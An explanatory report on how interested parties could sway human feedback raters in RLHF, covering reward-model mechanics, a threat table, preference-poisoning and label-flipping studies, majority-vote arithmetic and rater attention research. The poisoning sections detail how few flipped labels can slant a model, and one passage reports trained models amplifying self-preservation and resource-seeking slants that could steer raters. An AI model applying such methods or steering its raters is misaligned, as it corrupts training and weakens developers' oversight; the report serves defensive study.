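# Protecting human feedback raters from coordinated persuasion by interested parties

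## How raters' judgments shape a model, and what swaying them means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to give answers that people prefer. Raters, also called labelers or annotators, read a model's answers and judge which ones are better. The developer collects many of these judgments, trains a second model to predict them, and adjusts the first model until the second scores its answers highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the usual form of the method to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model, and its fame to ChatGPT.

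A small number of raters can thereby affect what a large number of people read. *Inside 'Project Lily'*, an investigation by Cox (2026) for the news site 404 Media, reported that in September 2026 OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to rate ChatGPT's replies. ChatGPT had more than 900 million users. An interested party is anyone who gains if a model behaves in a particular way, whether a manufacturer, a government, a political movement or another AI system. Coordinated persuasion is an organised effort by such a party to move many raters' judgments in one direction.

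### One comparison, from prompt to trained model

Suppose a user asks whether to buy a water filter, and the model writes two answers. In answer A, it advises the user to check the water supplier's test results first and explains how. In answer B, it recommends a filter straight away and describes what to look for in one. A rater reads both and picks A. That choice is a preference comparison, the basic unit of most RLHF data.

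Very little of a rater's thinking reaches the model. Lambert notes that one early interface at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, let raters show on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred one answer to the other, but training used only which answer won. Meta used the strength of preference when it trained Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, so OpenAI averaged the pairs from each prompt to keep long rankings from dominating.

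The developer uses the comparisons to train a reward model, which is usually a copy of the language model altered to output a single number, the reward r, for any prompt and answer. The standard link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If r(A) is 1.5 and r(B) is 0.5, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that a rater picks A is σ(1), or about 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. After every comparison, training adjusts the rewards to make the observed choice more probable, and the adjustment is larger when that choice was predicted to be less likely. In the first example, a vote for B shrinks the difference about 2.7 times as much as a vote for A widens it.

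The same formula read backwards gives a feel for what swaying raters does. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, the best-fitting gap is ln(73/27), or about 1. Should a filter manufacturer win over 12 of those 73, the gap falls to ln(61/39), about 0.45. Should it win over 24, B comes out slightly ahead. (Real reward models seldom have a hundred votes on one pair. They have a few votes on each of many thousands of pairs and must generalise, so the effect of any one campaign is less tidy than this.)

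Only differences between rewards affect the model's predictions, so adding 10 to every reward changes none of them. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, accordingly describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". This is a problem for a rating programme because the fitting procedure contains no independent standard of a good answer against which swayed ratings would look wrong. If the raters have shifted together, the reward model fits the shifted preference.

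In the last stage, the language model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Too much of this training produces answers that score well but read badly, so developers subtract a penalty from the score for drifting away from the starting model. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for this final stage. A preference for checking test results before buying, learned from a question about kitchen taps, may carry over to answers about air purifiers or food supplements. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, making the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

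In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) give the clearest demonstration that training on raters' judgments can pick up a slant nobody asked for. They trained a small language model so that, on prompts containing the phrase "can you", its better answers tended to include the word "AI" and its worse answers did not. A judge, GPT-4.1, then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers had otherwise similar content, the judge preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time. Yet the reward model trained on those rankings gave the higher score to the answer with "AI" in 77% of such pairs, and after reinforcement learning the share of answers containing the word rose from 19% to 100%. A survey of human raters produced preference data with the same skew. Milder optimisation, in which the reward model picks the best of several answers, also amplified promotion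 of Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike, as well as sexist, populist and militarist messages.

The slant in that experiment came from the model's own answers, not from swayed judges, but it spread for a reason that also applies to swayed raters. A comparison shows which answer won but not why, so any consistent pattern in the choices can end up in the model. Consistency seems to matter a good deal, because the amplification disappeared when Hahm and colleagues removed the link between the slant and the quality of the answers. A campaign that moved raters a little, in inconsistent directions, would probably achieve far less than one that taught them all to favour the same recognisable feature.

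### Three sources of ratings

Paid raters supply the most deliberate judgments. A developer usually hires them through a data vendor, and the two companies agree on long written instructions. Lambert describes a small contract as worth around $500,000 and lasting six weeks, with weekly deliveries and much of the early work expected to be discarded. The contractors in Cox's investigation read a real user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of replies. Their guide asks for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Because the developer or its vendor chooses the raters and sets their tasks, it can test them, retrain them and discard their work.

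Users rate answers while using a chat product, though the developer neither recruited nor instructed them. Many products show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and some occasionally show two answers for the user to choose between. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer, so it is not a preference comparison, but some algorithms can train on such ratings directly. Outsiders often cannot tell how user ratings are used. Lambert says that some applications use them for training and others only to compare model versions.

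Voters on public comparison sites are volunteers. On the best known site, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site ranks models by these votes. An interested party does not need to find the raters, because it can cast votes itself or ask its supporters to vote.

### What human ratings still do in 2026

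Much of the training signal no longer comes from people. Automatic tests can check whether a mathematical answer is right or a program runs, and reinforcement learning on such verifiable rewards makes up a growing share of training. Where no test exists, a language model can grade answers, often against a rubric, which is a list of criteria written for that prompt. The main reason for the change is price. Lambert estimates that a human preference costs a dollar or more in 2026, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI judgment costs less than a cent.

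Companies still use human ratings. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports using crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists preference data among the material used in reinforcement learning, but doesn't give the human share. Internal OpenAI documents that Cox saw show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human-like. Some research also supports having AI graders handle most comparisons and people handle the difficult ones. Lambert points out that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models.

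The pattern suggests that human judgment now matters most for tone, tact, safety and advice on questions without an agreed answer. If so, the shrinking volume of human data offers little reassurance. An interested party has little hope of persuading raters that a failing program passes its tests, and little reason to try. It has much more to gain from swaying advice on whether to buy the filter or how to describe a disputed law, which automatic tests cannot settle. Each swayed rater may also have more influence because fewer ratings inform each of these judgments.

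### Four ways to corrupt ratings

The filter manufacturer could get its way by several routes, and a defence against one may do nothing about another.

- **Persuading honest raters.** The manufacturer runs a campaign that leaves raters believing that tap water is generally unsafe. They then prefer answer B and mean it. Each is a swayed rater, someone who reports an honest opinion that an interested party has changed.
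- **Paying raters to lie.** The raters still think A is better and choose B for money. People who knowingly give false ratings as part of a group are colluding raters.
- **Posing as raters.** The manufacturer's staff, or software they control, open accounts and do the rating themselves.
- **Altering stored labels.** The raters choose A, and someone with access to the database changes the entry to B. Experimenters imitate this route when they flip labels in a finished dataset to find out how much corruption a model can absorb.

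All four can leave the same row in the training data, with B chosen and A rejected, but they differ in what other evidence they leave. An altered label conflicts with the rater's memory and perhaps with a log or a backup. An impostor has an account, a device and a payment address that may not match a real person. A bribe requires a payment and an accomplice who knows the truth and could report it.

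A swayed rater leaves an investigator much less evidence, because both the rater's identity and the answer are genuine. Programmes commonly use attention checks, but these only test whether someone has read the instructions, so the swayed rater passes them. Gold questions, which have a known correct answer, catch the problem only if they touch the subject of the campaign, and a contested subject may have no known correct answer. The rater can give sincere reasons for a choice and will probably make the same choice again a week later. Agreement between raters, which managers often treat as a sign of quality, can even rise because the campaign has given people the same opinion.

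Averaging more ratings does not help much against coordinated persuasion. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has low bias, while AI feedback is the reverse. Collecting more human ratings works because individual errors tend to cancel out. But coordinated persuasion biases every affected rater in the same direction, so more ratings from the same pool only measure that bias more precisely.

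Even without outside persuasion, raters tend to favour long answers, certain formatting, strong openings and replies that flatter the user's stated beliefs. Lambert warns that these biases pass easily into the finished model. An investigator who finds that raters favour answer B therefore has to rule out innocent explanations, such as B being longer, before suspecting the manufacturer. Raters may also have been persuaded by the answer itself, if the model wrote it in a way that misled them, with no outside campaign involved.

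### Persuasion, disagreement and open argument

A programme that treated every unexpected rating as a sign of persuasion would also do harm. Raters disagree for good reasons. One who grew up with contaminated water may put more weight on caution than one who did not, and collecting judgments from varied people is partly meant to capture such differences. Raters also change their minds when they learn something new or hear a sound argument. For example, a rater might read a published study of lead in old pipes and then rate water filters more favourably.

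The test that separates these cases is whether the rater would give the same judgment with full information, enough time and no contact with the interested party. The rater with the childhood memory would, so that judgment stands, however unusual it is. The judgment of the rater who read the study also stands, even if the manufacturer paid for the study and sent it round, provided that the findings hold up and that knowing who paid would not change the rater's mind. That rater was persuaded by the information, which would have been just as persuasive from anyone else. A rater has been swayed if they prefer B after seeing a run of alarming posts, but would return to A on learning that the posts described a single faulty well and that the manufacturer had paid for them. A rater who picks B by skimming also fails the test, but for lack of time, which is an attention problem and calls for a different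 remedy.

The developer also has interests, and it tells raters openly what to value. When it asks for warmth in its instruction guide, a rater who prefers bluntness still marks the warmer answer higher. The developer is steering the rater, but the rater knows who is asking and that the task is to apply the guide. Raters whom a manufacturer secretly tries to sway don't know who is influencing them or that they are applying someone else's preferences. The developer's instructions may still be unwise, and outsiders who never see the guide cannot judge them.

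A programme can only approximate the test, because no one can observe what a rater would have thought in other circumstances. It can show the same pair of answers to comparable raters whom the campaign has not reached, give them the relevant evidence and remove the time limit. If they split as the original raters did, persuasion becomes a less likely explanation. Another weakness is that somebody must decide what "full information" includes. A manager convinced that filters are a waste of money could assemble a one-sided file, find that raters briefed with it choose A, and discard every vote for B as swayed. A briefing may not settle questions of value, and two raters who both pass the test can still choose different answers.

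## Estimating who could sway the raters and how much it would take

A programme cannot run that test on every contested rating, so it has to judge where an interested party is likely to apply pressure. It records its conclusions in a threat assessment, which states what each party wants the model to do, how it could reach raters, how many judgments it would have to change and whether it could afford to. The numbers will be rough, but a manager can use them to see whether the danger lies in thirty comparisons about water filters or in three thousand spread across the dataset.

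### Actors, aims and routes

An interested party's aim is useful in an assessment only if someone could count the model's answers that fulfil it. For example, "the manufacturer wants the model to recommend a filter before it suggests a water test" lets an assessor identify the comparisons that matter, those in which one answer does this and the other does not. "The manufacturer wants good publicity" is too vague to estimate. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes the same point about flattery. Only "mixed pairs", which compare an answer that agrees with the user with one that corrects the user, can shift the relative reward of the two kinds of answer.

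The table below is a starting list. It describes incentives and opportunities, and doesn't imply that any of these parties has acted on them.

| Actor | Likely aim | Routes to raters | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with a product | Recommendations for the product | Advertising, sponsored articles, posts where raters gather, bribes | Does not know who the raters are or what they will see |
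| Government | Its own account of a disputed law or event | State media, pressure on vendors and raters within its borders | Diplomatic cost if exposed |
| Political movement | Its framing of contested issues | Members who sign up as raters, social media campaigns | Hard to keep secret among many members |
| Rival developer | A worse or less safe competitor | Shared data vendors, former raters | Legal risk, and tests before release may reveal the damage |
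| Staff of the developer or vendor | A personal cause, or a commercial target | Writing the guide, choosing pairs, discarding ratings | Colleagues and access logs |
| The model itself | Whatever slant its earlier training left | The answers that raters read | Raters may notice the slant |

Most of these parties could afford to pay raters. A manufacturer that paid raters ten dollars per comparison to favour its filter, towards the upper end of Lambert's prices for a human preference, would spend only $5,000 on 500 comparisons. Finding the people who will see those comparisons is much harder. An assessor should therefore spend less time guessing at budgets than finding out who can learn the raters' names, where raters talk to one another, and who sees the pairs in advance.

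By that standard, insiders rank near the top. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a hostile training platform that picks out the comparisons on a chosen topic, swaps the winning and losing answers in some or all of them, and leaves the rest of the data alone, so that the reward model goes wrong on that topic. Where ratings come from public votes, an interested party doesn't need an insider. One dataset used in *Best-of-Venom* (2024) has 349,000 training pairs derived from an online community's up- and down-votes.

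The model has the most reliable access to raters, because they read what it writes. In experiments by Hahm and colleagues, the slants that grew included self-preservation and requests for more information or resources, as well as brands and politics. In their human survey, the planted word "AI" appeared only in the preferred answer in 36% of pairs and only in the rejected answer in 1.3%. The researchers planted this slant themselves, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces a model that steers its raters.

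### What the record holds

The research on corrupted preference data documents no outside campaign to persuade paid raters. Researchers describe attackers who might try, then alter public datasets themselves to test the effects. The best documented influence on paid raters is the developer's own instruction guide, of the kind Cox described at OpenAI.

This is weak evidence of safety because developers publish little about their raters, and a rater who has sincerely changed their mind has nothing to report. An assessor should treat the frequency of such campaigns as unknown and base the estimate on what a campaign would have to achieve.

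### How few changed labels can alter a model

Laboratory attacks have changed models' behavior substantially by corrupting a small share of the labels. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model long-winded, which has a commercial motive because many providers charge by length. Their method, RankPoison, first collects the pairs in which raters preferred the shorter answer. It keeps those that an uncorrupted reward model scores as nearly equal, so that flipping the preference does little visible harm to quality. It then flips the preferences in the pairs with the largest difference in length, up to 5% of the dataset.

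After training on the altered data, LLaMA-7B gave a longer answer on 73% of prompts than the same model trained on unaltered data, and its average answer grew from 63 tokens to 86. The reward model's accuracy at telling safe answers from harmful ones fell only from 69.9% to 69.0%, so a routine accuracy check would probably have missed the change, though the trained model's share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%. Altered labels can also promote features other than length. When Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of labels in favour of exclamation marks, the rate at which these appeared rose from 1.7% to 76%.

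In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 models and found that their vulnerability to poisoned preference data varied widely. In 3% of pairs, they had a language model rewrite the winning answer to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, and they added the question "What do you think?" to the prompt as a trigger. After training with DPO, the trigger increased how often Qwen-1.5-14b mentioned the target by an average of 82 percentage points across the four targets, but changed the rate for Yi-1.5-9b by less than one point. The effect also varied by target within the same model. For Llama-2-7b, the increase was 96 points for Trump and 4 for Tesla. Larger models were not consistently less vulnerable.

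Fu and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned data between 0.01% and 5%, and found that the logarithm of the mention rate rose roughly linearly with that share. They conclude that even minimal poisoning can change a model substantially. The results for one small model, Phi-2, are a reason for caution. On its fitted line, each extra percentage point of poisoned data multiplies its mentions of Tesla by about 2.6, but the starting rate is under 0.1%, so 3% poisoning brings it only to about 1.2%. Because growth is slow at first, a campaign that changes very few labels may barely raise the mention rate.

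How much data an attacker must poison also depends on the training method. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) report in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to cause harmful behaviour in models trained with DPO, whereas attacks that plant a trigger in models trained with the older reinforcement-learning method needed at least 4%. How well a method tolerates noisy data is a poor guide to how well it resists poisoning. When Fu and colleagues tried rDPO, a variant built to cope with mislabelled pairs, their average damage score fell only from 30.0 to 28.6.

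In later work, *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) study how few labels an attacker needs to flip. The attacker is an annotator who can change labels but not prompts or answers. They start with a reward model that describes each answer by a fixed list of numerical features. In their idealised setting, the labels affect the fitted rewards only through a sum over pairs of the difference between the two answers' features. Two sets of flips with the same sum therefore produce the same reward model, so an attacker can begin with any set that works and search for a smaller one.

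Starting from RankPoison's 5%, this search removed 20% to 30% of the flips on a dataset of about 161,000 pairs and 8% to 13% on one of about 74,000. It removed none on a dataset of 3,820 pairs, because the models had more features than there were training pairs and the data contained no redundancy. Removing flips could also weaken the attack. With 30% fewer flips on the largest dataset, Phi-3.5-mini's answers lengthened by 27% instead of 55%.

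Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study a simplified form of DPO in which flipping a given label always pushes training by the same amount in the same direction. The attacker needs a few flips whose pushes add up to the desired change. One of their methods picks the pair whose push is closest in direction to the change still required, subtracts that push, and repeats. On a set of 50 real preference pairs, it found 7 flips that moved the model to the target, in about a seventh of a millisecond. They also tested 401 pairs with a ten-flip solution. These counts are weak evidence of how hard a real target would be to reach, because the researchers chose the flips first and defined the target as the result of those flips.

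Their limits on what an attacker can do are more useful to an assessor. If 100 flips all push in the same direction, they have 100 times the force of one, but if they are unrelated, they have at most 10 times the force of the strongest, because their combined force grows with the square root of their number. This supports the earlier suspicion that a campaign needs a consistent message.

Adding pairs is harder for attackers than flipping existing ones. Yang and colleagues interpret the theory in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) as showing that the number of added pairs must grow in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

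### Why persuasion would need more labels

Nearly all these attackers know things an outside persuader would not. Wang and colleagues assume the attacker can access the whole dataset, which they call a worst case. Kusaka and colleagues describe their attacker as an annotator, but give them the full labelled dataset and knowledge of the reward model's structure. Fu and colleagues let the attacker rewrite answers and edit prompts. A real rater sees only the pairs in their own queue, and a manufacturer trying to persuade them sees none. The published percentages therefore apply much better to a dishonest employee or platform than to an advertising campaign.

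The damage from flipped labels depends largely on which pairs are chosen. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into recognisable features, to find the comparison pairs from which a reward model learned most about safety, and then flipped their labels. Flipping 0.5% of about 102,000 pairs, or roughly 500, lowered a one-billion-parameter reward model's safety score from 92.3 to 83.1. Flipping 5% lowered it to 71.8, while the model's score on ordinary chat did not fall. When 5% of pairs were flipped at random, the safety score was 92.8.

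Random flips understate the effect of persuasion because they have no consistent aim. RLHFPoison includes a closer comparison, a control condition in which labels were flipped on randomly chosen pairs from among those where the longer answer had lost. Every flip therefore favoured length, but nobody selected the most effective ones. The average answer grew by 10 tokens, a little under half of RankPoison's gain, and the model's answers were longer on 57% of prompts, not much above chance. The share of harmful answers nearly doubled, to 13.7%. A persuader who cannot choose the pairs may need more labels and do more unintended damage, which gives the developer a better chance of noticing.

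Persuasion is also partial. Someone who flips a label in a database changes it with certainty, whereas a campaign that makes a rater ten percentage points more likely to choose answer B changes one judgment in ten. The other nine come out as they would have anyway. A rough estimate of the labels changed is:

labels changed = N × t × m × r × d

Here N is the number of comparisons, t the share on the topic, m the share of those that are mixed pairs, r the share of ratings given by people the campaign reached, and d the average shift in their probability of choosing the party's answer. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons with one rating each. If 1% concern drinking water, and 60% of those pair an answer recommending a filter with one giving different advice, there are 600 mixed pairs. If the manufacturer reaches half the raters and makes them ten percentage points more likely to choose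 the filter answer, it changes about 30 labels.

Thirty labels are 0.03% of the dataset, far below any rate that did damage in the experiments above, but they are 5% of the comparisons about filters. For a narrow aim, the second figure is probably the better guide. The 3% poisoning rate in PoisonBench is likewise a share of all pairs. Fu and colleagues added the trigger only to the poisoned pairs, so practically everything the model learned about the trigger came from poisoned examples. An outside campaign, by contrast, would have to compete with honest ratings on the same topic.

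Whether 30 labels are enough depends on how close the vote would be among unpersuaded raters. If 30% of them would choose the filter answer, it wins 180 of the 600 comparisons and needs another 120 to tie. If 45% would choose it, it wins 270, and the 30 extra votes produce a tie. Contested topics therefore deserve most of the attention, and a small pilot with raters the campaign has not reached can show which topics are close.

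Developers can use this estimate to apply a defence from *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), which requires an upper limit, K, on the number of flipped labels. The method calculates how much flipping each pair's label could shift training, which does not depend on which answer won, and removes the K pairs that could shift it most. The mathematical guarantee no longer covers the attack if K is too low, but setting K too high discards good comparisons in which the two answers differ most. A gentler version gives the high-influence pairs less weight instead of removing them.

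### What a majority vote does to a small shift

Many programmes collect several ratings of an item and keep the majority choice. Suppose five raters judge each item independently, and each picks the interested party's answer with probability 0.3. The party wins whenever three or more of them pick it:

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16

So it wins 16% of items. Persuasion that moves every rater from 0.3 to 0.4 raises this to 32%. The same sum for other panels gives:

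| Chance that each rater picks the party's answer | 1 rater | 5 raters | 25 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 16% | 2% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 68% | 85% |

Larger panels help in the first two rows, but less than they seem to. In 1,000 items, the move from 0.3 to 0.4 wins the party about 154 more items with panels of five and about 136 more with panels of 25, which cost five times as much. The larger panel mostly removes wins the party would have had without any campaign. A panel of 101 would hold the party's win rate after persuasion to about 2%, but few programmes could pay for it.

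Once the average passes one half, adding raters helps the interested party, because the pool now favours the filter. At an average of 0.6, going from five raters to 25 raises the party's share of items from 68% to 85%.

The manufacturer could raise the average from 0.3 to 0.4 by moving every rater that far, or by controlling one rater in seven who always votes its way and leaving the rest alone. Controlling two in seven would raise the average to 0.5. A theorem on voting implies that raters can also have their own reasons to misreport. If raters discuss their answers, they no longer judge independently, and a panel of 25 may protect no better than a much smaller one.

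An overall average can look safe even when a campaign has swayed most raters on some topics. Suppose each rater's chance of siding with the party stays at 0.2 on half the items but rises to 0.6 on the other half, for an average of 0.4. The party then wins the majority vote on 37% of items with five raters and 42% with 25. An assessor who saw only the average would recommend larger panels, which would increase the party's wins, so the assessment needs a separate estimate for each topic that an interested party cares about.

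## Measuring how much attention raters give

How far a campaign shifts raters (d in the estimate above) depends partly on how closely they read. A rater who works through both answers about the water filter may notice that answer B never explains what is wrong with the tap water, while one who skims sees that B is longer, sounds certain and matches a warning friends have been sharing.

Survey researchers call the second way of working satisficing. The psychologist Jon Krosnick used the term for people who give a merely acceptable answer to a question that takes effort to answer well. Some consider only part of the relevant information, while others consider none and pick the first acceptable option or give every item the same score. In a preference comparison, a satisficing rater might read response A, find nothing wrong with it and choose it without reading B. People satisfice more when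 the task is hard, when they lack the skill for it or when they don't much care about the result.

Random clicking favours no party's message, but it pulls a lopsided vote towards a tie. If one rater in four clicks at random, an answer favouring the filter manufacturer that 30% of attentive raters would choose gets 35% of the votes, so the manufacturer has to persuade fewer raters to win a majority. Raters who choose by surface features are a greater danger, because an interested party can supply those features.

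### Weighing arguments and following cues

The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed around 1980, describes two ways people respond to persuasion. "Elaboration" means thinking an argument through. People with the motivation and ability to do so take the "central route" and change their minds or not based on the quality of the arguments. Other people take the "peripheral route" and rely on cues, such as who is speaking, how confident the speaker sounds, how long the message is or how many others agree with it.

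*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) tested the idea on 145 students at the University of Missouri. Each student heard a recording arguing that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. Half the students read that the change might come the following year, when it would affect them, and half read that it was ten years away. Half heard eight strong arguments backed by data, and half heard eight weak ones that relied on opinion and anecdote. The experimenters attributed the recording either to a commission chaired by a Princeton professor or to a class at a local high school. The table gives the resulting differences in agreement, in units of roughly one standard deviation.

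| When the exam would start | Strong rather than weak arguments | Expert rather than non-expert source |
|---|---|---|
| Next year | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| In ten years | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Students with something at stake responded to the arguments and hardly at all to the source. For students with nothing at stake, the source made a clear difference, and the effect of the arguments was too small to distinguish from chance. Both groups remembered about the same number of arguments, so an attention check that asks what an answer contained would not have distinguished the students who weighed the arguments from those who relied on the source.

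Most raters resemble the students with nothing at stake, because the user is a stranger and the advice will not affect the rater's own water. A quality score or the fear of losing work gives raters a reason to be careful, but only about whatever the score measures. Petty and colleagues also expected attention to depend on distraction and on how many people share responsibility for a judgment. A rater who knows that four others will judge the same item may put less thought into it.

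Attention protects raters against cues but not against strong arguments, which an interested party can build from selected facts. In the Missouri experiment, only students who had a stake in the exam and heard strong arguments agreed significantly more than a comparison group that had heard no recording. Careful reading should make a campaign of slogans less effective, but it could make raters more open to a well-sourced, one-sided report.

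### How well the model has held up

Later researchers have had mixed success reproducing such results. *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion* (Johnson and Eagly, 1989) pooled the earlier experiments and found that the effect of caring about an issue depended on why people cared. People whose own prospects were at stake responded more to strong arguments and, less consistently, resisted weak ones. When an issue involved their lasting values, people were harder to persuade overall.

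In *Does Traditional Advertising Theory Apply to the Digital World?* (2015), Kerr, Schultz and colleagues repeated a related 1983 experiment on razor advertisements. With 673 participants in Australia, the UK and the US, they reproduced 3 of its 27 findings. They also noted a concern in the literature that only researchers associated with Petty and Cacioppo obtained the predicted results. But their own test was weak in places. Only 36% of the Australian and American participants recognised the celebrities in the advertisements, compared with 94% in the original, which made the celebrities a weaker cue.

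Other replications tested whether people who enjoy thinking respond more to the quality of arguments than people who don't. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports a 2016 attempt with 2,365 participants. Strong arguments persuaded people more than weak ones, but the predicted difference between the two kinds of people did not appear. In *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017) then tried a revised procedure with 1,219 people at nine sites. They found the difference, but it accounted for only about 2% of the variation in attitudes. However, a 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects, described in Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, broadly supports the theory's central prediction.

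The evidence on particular cues is also uneven. *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) cites an experiment in which people judging by rule of thumb agreed more with nine arguments than with three. Chaiken (1980), however, found that less involved people responded to a likeable speaker and not to the number of arguments. FORRT's *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About* records a 2024 replication in which sounding certain helped experts by about a quarter of a standard deviation and had no reliable effect for non-experts. Some psychologists, including Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), reject the division into two routes and argue for a single process in which an expert's name is one more piece of evidence, but a hurried rater would still use whichever evidence takes the least effort.

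A programme can reasonably assume that raters who think less rely more on cues. But most of these experiments used students judging a single message, so the programme has to measure the size of the effect in its own raters.

### The time raters have

Many raters work under time targets. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *How is data work for AI counted* lists average handling time, a measure of speed, as one of the most widely used metrics in data work. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports on a survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15. Of those surveyed, 69% had to meet an average estimated time for their tasks, and more than half of them felt the time was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% had escalated or skipped tasks for this reason, and 33% did so frequently every week.

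Some interviewees described losing pay when they read properly. One worker had five minutes to check videos that could last three hours, and was paid for five minutes however long the check took. A former worker for the data vendor Outlier recalled five-minute tasks that included reading, grading and commenting on an essay-length text. At the survey's median wage of $15 an hour, a rater who is paid for five minutes but takes ten earns $7.50 an hour.

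Raters need subject knowledge as well as time. According to Communications Workers of America, Google used to encourage raters to pass specialised content to someone who knew the subject, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater who understands only half of an answer about water chemistry has to judge the rest by how it sounds. Fatigue may make this worse, since more than half of the raters surveyed had at least one other job.

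The survey is limited because a union has an interest in the subject, dissatisfied workers may have been more likely to respond, and some interviewees did work other than rating. Self-reports also cannot show how many ratings would have changed with more time or better pay, but they do identify which terms of employment a programme should test.

### When the same rater gives different answers

One sign of poor attention is judging the same thing differently on two occasions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such cases in PRISM, where people scored chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, where 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They paired identical or very similar items rated by the same person. Scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help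 you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded but equivalent requests for a way to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent people from PluriHarms, the majority's view of whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues summarise the effect of filtering as a shift of over 13 points in mean ratings, but dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points, if both halves gave equally many ratings.

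Filtering raters by consistency is risky. Someone who scores nearly every prompt above 90 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may select strict raters as well as careful ones. A campaign that gave raters a fixed opinion would also make them more consistent, so the filter would keep the swayed raters and discard the undecided ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the trained model.

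*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, March 2026) reported a different kind of instability, in which raters justify answers they had rejected. Fifty workers on Prolific, a site that recruits people for research, each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and explained some of their choices. For four of the pairs, the page asking for an explanation presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Their explanations of swapped choices were about as long as their explanations of real ones and took about as long to write. All the participants had an approval rate of at least 95% on the site.

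The result is easy to overstate. Wu did not test whether the swap changed anyone's later preferences, although he cites earlier experiments on faces and politics in which a swap did. In 21% of cases the explanation drew on the swapped answer, which suggests the participant had accepted it. In 35% the explanation still matched the original choice, and in another 36% it was too vague to match either. Participants also saw one answer at a time when explaining their choice, while many rating tools keep both on screen.

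The experiment casts doubt on two safeguards. A written reason is poor evidence that a rater read the answers, especially if it would fit any answer. A rater's memory is also a poor defence against altered labels. If an auditor shows raters their stored choices and asks whether they stand by them, they may sincerely defend a choice somebody else entered.

### Inattention, ambiguity or no opinion

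The person who scored a greeting at 10, 50 and 100 may not have been paying attention, may have been unsure what the scale meant, or may have had no opinion about greetings. Ghafouri and colleagues favour the last explanation. They examined 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to an identical answer. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes" (responses from people with no real opinion), 14 as opinions formed on the spot, four as measurement faults and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

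That classification does not rule out inattention. The researchers assigned a case to the first group largely because the content gave no plausible basis for a preference, but careless scoring of a greeting would look the same. They reply that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and rate unambiguous items consistently. This is good evidence that carelessness isn't the whole explanation, but passing an occasional check doesn't show that a rater read every item closely.

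A programme can separate the explanations for inconsistent ratings by changing one condition at a time. Inattentive raters make mistakes on easy pairs as well as hard ones, and should improve when they have more time. If the instructions are ambiguous, each rater's answers should become more consistent after the developer says whether "helpful" means informative, comforting or practical. Raters who always apply their own meaning will look consistent even before this change, so someone also has to ask them what they think the word means. If raters have time, understand the guide and still switch between two answers, they probably have no settled preference. A "no preference" button, paid like any other choice, lets them report that.

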